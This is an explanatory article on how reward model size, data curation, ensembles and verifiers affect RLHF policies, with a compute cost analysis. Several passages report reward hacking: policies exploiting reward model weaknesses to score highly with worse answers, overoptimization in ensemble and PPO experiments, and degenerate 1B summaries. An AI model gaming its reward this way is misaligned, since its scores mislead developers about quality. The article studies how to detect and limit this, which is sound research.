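The assumption that each response's quality is independent of the others' is a bigger problem. Under this assumption, learning that one proof is sound gives no information about a nearly identical proof. But a policy in training mostly writes responses that appear in no dataset, and a reward model is useful only because it can generalize to them. A larger model's knowledge might help most with this generalization. The formula therefore doesn't limit what real reward models can do, and a larger one may well learn more from the same comparisons.

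### Small reward models trained on curated data

In practice, better data has let small reward models overtake much larger ones, at least on benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with 0.6B to 8B parameters on 26 million curated pairs. Their 1.7B model averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70B parameters, averaged 73.8. (The 70B model still won on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.)

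The quality of the pairs mattered far more than their number. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting dataset did not improve results. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the 70B one.

To curate the data, annotators first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and running code where necessary. The team trained a reward model, found the checked pairs that it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from a large public pool. Language models then relabeled the retrieved pairs, with human-checked examples in their prompts. After eight such rounds, the team filtered the rest of the pool automatically, partly by agreement with a reward model trained only on human-checked labels. In one test, human curation raised the average score by 2.3 points, while relabeling by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

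Aouad and colleagues' formula has no term for label quality, because the errors in their model are random and average out in a large dataset. But errors in public preference data, such as a bias toward long answers, are often consistent, and more data of the same kind reinforces them. That is probably why the 12 million extra pairs didn't help.

Larger reward models still scored higher when trained on the same curated data, with the average rising from 70.9 for a 0.6B Qwen3 model to 79.3 for an 8B one. Starting from Llama instead of Qwen3 made almost as much difference, raising the 8B average to 85.8.

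The team also used its reward models to train two policies. The table gives average scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 8B, first generation | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 27B, first generation | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| 4B, curated data | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| 8B, curated data | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both policies, the new 4B reward model did better than the old 27B one. Replacing the old 8B model with the new 4B model added 9.3 and 6.4 points, at least twice the gain from switching to the old 27B model.

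This is good evidence that data can make up for size, but the comparison favors the new models. The training prompts came from the same pool as the new models' preference data, and NVIDIA had found that familiar prompts make RLHF more stable. The old 27B model also comes from the Gemma family, and neither policy does. Even 26 million preference pairs don't cover everything, since an 8B model from this series did poorly as the reward model for the code policy in the CodeScaler experiments.

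### Data that only larger models can use

A small reward model may be unable to learn from some kinds of data. *WorldPM* tests how its preference models change as they train on more preference pairs from the Stack Exchange forums. On six tests with definite answers, such as mathematics and programming, the 1.5B model did not improve. The 7B model improved slightly on two of them but got worse on some harder ones, including graduate-level science. The 72B model kept improving on all six.

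The team then fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on three smaller preference datasets, with and without first training them on the forum data. The table shows the published accuracies averaged over eight tests with definite answers.

| Fine-tuning pairs | 7B | 7B after forum data | 72B | 72B after forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| about 100,000 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
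| about 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

With 7,000 pairs, the forum data raised the 7B model's score to that of a 72B model trained without it. So data can make up for a tenfold difference in size, provided the larger model doesn't get the data too. When both models get the forum data, the larger one leads by about 5 points with all three datasets. When neither does, its lead grows from 2.4 points with the smallest dataset to 5.7 with the largest. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so this growth isn't due to quantity alone.

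The 7B and 72B reward models scored about the same on subjective tasks, partly because the test labels favored long and heavily formatted answers. After the team corrected for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on labels from GPT-4. It also picked better answers in best-of-256 sampling on ArenaHard. A larger reward model may therefore help with subjective tasks more than the uncorrected scores suggest.

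More preference data or a larger reward model can reduce reliance on length. Early in training, a reward model correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which the better answer was longer, but only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. As the model saw more pairs, its accuracy rose slowly when the better answer was shorter and barely changed when it was longer. Larger models also relied less on length.

Better data also improved policies. The team trained a 32B policy twice, each time with a different 72B reward model, only one of which had first been trained on the forum data. The policy trained with that reward model scored 64.5 on an internal code test and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for the other policy.

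### Several small reward models instead of one large one

A developer can also combine several reward models, in the hope that a response which fools one of them won't fool the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models that differ only in their random seed:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalizes disagreement

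Suppose all five reward models give a sound answer a score of 1. Four of them give a flawed answer 0.5, and the last gives it 6 by mistake. The flawed answer wins on the mean, by 1.6 to 1, but loses on the lowest score, by 0.5 to 1. With λ at 0.5, it also loses on the penalized mean, because its variance of 4.84 lowers its score to −0.82.

In best-of-N sampling with 44M-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization in best-of-N sampling, but averaging the ensemble's rewards led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods prevented overoptimization only when combined with a KL penalty, though a small coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2,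 which noticeably reduced the policy's gains.

Ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models, and they still helped with 1.3B reward models, nearly as large as the 1.4B policy. Wolf and colleagues found that combining reward models helped more at 160M than at 70M, although taking the mean brought no significant gain over a single reward model.

An ensemble saves compute over a larger reward model mainly when the developer would have to pretrain the larger language model. The ensemble only requires fine-tuning the same small model several times, but many developers can download a larger model instead of pretraining one. Running five reward models also takes about as much compute as running one that is five times the size, so an ensemble of five should be compared with that single larger model.

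Ensembles also can't remove mistakes that all their members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are as informative as 1.67 independent ones, and no number of judges is more informative than 2 independent ones. Penalizing disagreement doesn't correct shared errors, because judges that all overrate long answers will agree about them. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, so some outside measure of quality is needed.

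Reward models that start from the same language model and train on the same pairs are especially likely to share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite 2023 work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles did better if their members already differed before reward model training, though all members still shared some failures. An ensemble is therefore a good remedy for errors that vary with the random seed, but better data or a larger model looks more promising for a shared reliance on length.

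### Verifiers and reference answers

Developers can also make the reward model's task easier. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) describes how ByteDance did this for policies of about 25B and 150B parameters. Programs checked responses wherever possible, for example by running code. For other tasks with known answers, a generative reward model compared the response with the correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model selected the best of several responses from the SFT model, and the generative reward model used that as its reference.

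Scores on the tasks with automatic checks rose throughout training. Scores on tasks where the reward model was given the correct answer rose until about step 2,800, while scores on tasks without a correct answer peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell. Giving the reward model the correct answer thus seems to have extended useful training by about a third, without making the reward model larger. The tasks also differed, though, and creative writing may have had less room to improve.

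In the same project, the team added five million RLHF prompts to its original one million and saw no improvement. The reward model rated the policy's response above the reference on about 90% of the new prompts. But when the team read these responses, it found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited the reward model's weaknesses.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy had exploited the reward model less. With these prompts, the 25B policy kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while with the original dataset it did not. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results. The team also moved code and mathematics to the start of training, and the two changes together raised the 150B policy's score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6.

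The choice of prompts probably helped partly because of how the reward model spread its scores. Without a correct answer to compare against, the reward model gave similar responses almost the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from, as Razin and colleagues' theory predicts. Automatic checks and scoring against a correct answer separated similar responses much better.

In this case the reward model was limiting the gains from more data, and ByteDance got around the limit by changing the prompts and the order of training. It didn't vary the reward model's size, so a larger one might also have made some of the discarded prompts useful.

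## How laboratories pair the two sizes, and what it costs

A laboratory training a model for release must choose one pairing of sizes, and it considers stability and compute as well as quality. InstructGPT's largest policy had a reward model one twenty-ninth its size, while NVIDIA has used reward models nine times as large as the policy.

### A reward model much smaller than the policy

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters using the same 6B reward model. In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues explain that they decided against a 175B reward model because its training was less stable, although it could reach a lower validation loss. The instability was a particular problem because PPO's value function started as a copy of the reward model and then kept training alongside the policy. A 175B reward model and value function would also have greatly increased the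 compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained well at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies. Using one reward model for every policy also made the policies easier to compare.

The appendix gives no figures for the claim about equally strong policies. A small reward model was clearly enough for a large improvement, since labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. It is less clear whether a larger reward model would have added anything. In OpenAI's later experiment, the differences between reward models grew as training went on, so the preliminary runs may have been too short to show a difference.

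Two years later, the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) still described the reward model as usually much smaller than the language model. But the instability doesn't seem to affect all large reward models. NVIDIA trained a 72B reward model with the same kind of pairwise loss, and RLHF was steadier with it than with a 7B one. NVIDIA also used GRPO, which has no value function that could become unstable.

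### Equal sizes

For the chat assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic trained policies and reward models in the same seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters. It used 52B reward models to train its 52B policies.

To separate the effects of the two sizes, they also trained one set of policies against a 52B reward model and another against reward models of each policy's own size. To check for overoptimization, they split the preference data in half. They used one half to train the reward models for policy training, and the other to train separate reward models that only scored the results.

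The smaller policies trained with reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly under the 52B reward model trained on the other half of the data, so matching the policy's size was not enough for a good result. The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because two 52B reward models probably share some errors, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Some runs with small models also became unstable and ended early. Nearly all the preference data came from 52B models, so the small policies' responses were unlike most of the responses that the reward models were trained on.

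The same paper gives a rough exchange rate between parameters and labels. For reward models trained on the helpfulness data, this formula approximates accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

Doubling the number of comparisons (D) adds as much to the reward model's accuracy as multiplying the number of parameters (P) by 2^(0.015/0.007), or about 4.4. A developer could use this ratio to compare the price of labels with the price of compute. But the pattern looked quite different on a summarization dataset, and a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to how well it trains a policy.

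In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started the reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and kept its architecture, apart from the output layer, so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the chat model. A reward model with less knowledge might reward a confident invention because it couldn't detect that it was false. This argument seems sound, but it applies equally to a larger reward model, which would presumably have more knowledge.

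In describing its reward models, Meta doesn't say what size it used for each Llama 2 policy, so the equal sizes are an inference from the shared checkpoints. Even if the sizes were equal, the smaller policies probably learned partly from a larger reward model, because they trained on responses that the 70B policy wrote and that Meta selected with its best reward model at the time.

### Why scaling both together can't isolate the cause

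Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. They used openly available Pythia models at three sizes and built each reward model from the SFT model of the same size. They measured how often the reward models agreed with human labels and with GPT-3.5:

| Size of policy and reward model | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
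|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The policies improved with size too. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B policy's summaries over the human-written ones almost 80% of the time. Two of the 1B runs overoptimized badly, reaching KL distances of about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries had no spaces between words.

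The poor result at 1B could come from the reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, or from the policy, which was the weakest of the three. Huang and colleagues didn't train the 1B policy with a 6.9B reward model, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The gains at larger sizes are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic's experiment is more informative because most of its policy sizes have one run with a matched reward model and one with a larger one.

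### Larger reward models for small policies

*Nemotron-Cascade* pairs a 72B reward model with an 8B policy, arguing that larger reward models better handle responses unlike those in their training data. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a larger ratio of 16, with a 27B reward model and a 1.7B policy. The policy's mathematics scores rose by 4 to 7 points, but the paper warns that much of the benefit could come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. A comparison with another judge of the same size controls for the reward model's knowledge, but it can't show whether the method would still work for a policy as strong as its judge.

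A laboratory training its largest model has no larger model of its own to use as the reward model. NVIDIA's reward model for its 550B policy, for example, was only as large as the policy. Results from small policies with much larger reward models may therefore be weak evidence about training at the frontier.

Some pairings are impossible to work out from public information, such as the one between Scale AI's 7B policy and GPT-4o-mini.

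### Policies that judge their own outputs

A policy can also judge its own responses, which makes the two sizes equal by construction. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about audio recordings, using a copy of the model's weights as the critic. For each question, the policy writes several chains of reasoning and the critic compares them in pairs. A chain's reward is its average result against the others, plus a separate reward based on the final answer:

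total reward = answer reward + α · average result against the other chains

This removes the need for an outside judge and keeps the critic's standard close to the policy's ability. But the critic may share the policy's misconceptions. If the model consistently mistakes a viola for a violin, its critic will probably accept reasoning with the same mistake. The answer reward gives some protection because it doesn't depend on the critic.

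In *ACE-RL* (2025), changing how the judge works mattered more than doubling its size. The paper compares an ordinary language model judge with a reward that checks whether a long piece of writing meets specific constraints. The table shows scores on WritingBench, a test of writing quality.

| Policy | Ordinary 4B judge | Ordinary 8B judge | 4B judge checking constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 59.57 | 61.25 | 71.30 |
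| 4B | 78.16 | 79.65 | 81.76 (judging itself) |

Doubling the size of the ordinary judge added 1.7 points for the small policy and 1.5 for the larger one. Having the 4B judge check constraints added 11.7 points for the small policy and 3.6 for the larger one. The 4B policy did better when it judged itself by checking constraints than with an ordinary judge twice its size. So self-judging isn't necessarily a handicap, at least if the judge's task is narrow enough.

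### Compute for each response token

Counting operations per token gives an estimate of how much compute a larger reward model adds. Reading or generating one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because working backward through the network to compute the update takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Let N be the policy's parameter count and R the reward model's, and assume that PPO's value function is as large as the reward model.

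| Step | PPO | GRPO without a KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the response | 2N | 2N |
| Reference model computes probabilities for the KL penalty | 2N | – |
| Policy trains on the response | 6N | 6N |
| Reward model scores the response | 2R | 2R |
| Value function makes its predictions | 2R | – |
| Value function trains on the response | 6R | – |
| Total | 10N + 10R | 8N + 2R |

Using InstructGPT's 175B policy with a 6B reward model and a 6B value function takes a total of 1,810 billion operations per response token. If both were 175B, the total would be 3,500 billion, so the smaller size reduces computation by about 48%.

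Most of that reduction comes from the value function. A 175B reward model with a 6B value function would take 2,148 billion operations, only 19% more than OpenAI's setup. OpenAI couldn't easily mix the sizes like this, because its value function started as a copy of the reward model.

GRPO removes the value function, which makes large reward models much more practical. For a 175B policy under GRPO, using a 6B reward model instead of a 175B one saves only 19%.

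Small policies are different, because a reward model can easily be many times larger than the policy. For the 8B policy in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which used GRPO with no KL term, the cost is:

- 80 billion operations per response token with an 8B reward model
- 208 billion with a 72B reward model, or 2.6 times as much

Under PPO, with a value function as large as the reward model, the 72B pairing would cost five times as much as the matched one.

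NVIDIA's actual ratio was probably well below 2.6, because the reward model processed only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Suppose the final answer makes up a tenth of the response, and an 8B reward model would also process only the answer. Each response token then takes 65.6 billion operations with the 8B reward model and 78.4 billion with the 72B one, about 1.2 times as many. A reward model nine times as large therefore looks like an improvement that takes fairly little extra compute.

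A generative reward model uses more compute than a numerical one because it writes reasoning as well as reading the responses. Yang and colleagues had theirs compare every pair of responses to a prompt. With eight responses, that makes 28 comparisons, and the model reads each response seven times. If its reasoning is as long as the two responses together, it processes 14 tokens for every response token, compared with one for a numerical reward model.

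For their mixture-of-experts models, the count should use active parameters, 3B for the policy and 22B for the judge. If the answer again makes up a tenth of the response, the judge takes about 62 billion operations per response token. The policy and its reference model together take 30 billion, so judging would use two thirds of the compute. A numerical reward model the same size as the judge would use about 13%.

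### What the count leaves out

A 72B reward model needs about 144 GB of memory for its weights at two bytes per parameter, even though it isn't being trained. That is slightly more than the roughly 128 GB needed to train an 8B policy, at about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state. A 235B mixture-of-experts judge needs even more, because all its parameters have to be available even if only 22B are active. Huang and colleagues had to move their reward model and reference model to CPU memory to train the 6.9B policy.

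A policy generates tokens one after another, while a numerical reward model reads the whole response at once, which uses the hardware much more efficiently. At Meta, splitting the Llama 2 policy across many GPUs slowed generation by about 20 times until the team began gathering a full copy of the weights on each machine first. When generation is slow, a larger reward model adds proportionally less to the total time. If each operation took five times as long during generation, the 72B reward model would multiply total time by 1.9 instead of 2.6. A generative reward model doesn't have this advantage, because it also has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

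This compute count assumes that the policy trains on each response once, as in InstructGPT and *Nemotron-Cascade*. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch, and Bai and colleagues made between one and four. With four passes, the GRPO total becomes 26N + 2R, and a run with the 72B reward model takes 1.6 times as much compute as a run with the 8B one. Under PPO, InstructGPT's sizes would still save 48% of the compute, because the value function repeats its updates too.

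Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into PPO to stop the policy from losing other skills. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as RLHF responses. If the examples were as long as the responses, this would add 48N to the compute count and cut the saving from the small reward model to about 14%. Training the reward model also takes compute. NVIDIA trained its 72B reward model on 82,000 pairs, then used it to score about 820,000 responses in an RLHF run. If all the responses were the same length, the training would take about 60% as much compute as the scoring, though NVIDIA could spread the training compute over several policies.

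### Testing reward models before a full run

A reward model's accuracy on a static benchmark is a poor guide to the policy it will produce, so developers should test candidate reward models in short training runs. A benchmark is still useful for ruling some out first, because NVIDIA found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test, which changed only the judge and kept the policy, optimizer, training schedule and response length the same. GPT-4o then scored the trained policies. An 8B generative judge raised the policy's score on science questions by 0.362, to 0.594. A 1.7B judge would have cost a developer less and produced a better policy. It used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, so it didn't have to generate a verdict.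 On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the policy trained with the probe gained 5.3 percentage points, with an error of about 3.7 points on its final score.

The final evaluator should be independent of the reward models under test. Meta found that its own reward model gave Llama 2 a higher win rate against ChatGPT than GPT-4 did. An evaluator from another model family, or a test with an answer key, reduces this bias. Reading some of the responses also helps, because flaws such as missing spaces between words are easy to spot.

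Chance can decide a close comparison between short runs, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* treats its smaller differences as unresolved until it has three runs of each setup. A short run can also miss a reward model's main advantage if that advantage only appears later in training. Extending the two best candidates until the independent score levels off or falls would be a reasonable compromise.

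The candidate reward models should also get the same compute, not just the same number of steps. If a 72B reward model makes each step take 2.6 times as much compute, the fair comparison is an 8B reward model with the saved compute used for more responses per prompt or better preference data. If the smaller model then produces an equally good policy, its lower memory use is a good reason to choose it.
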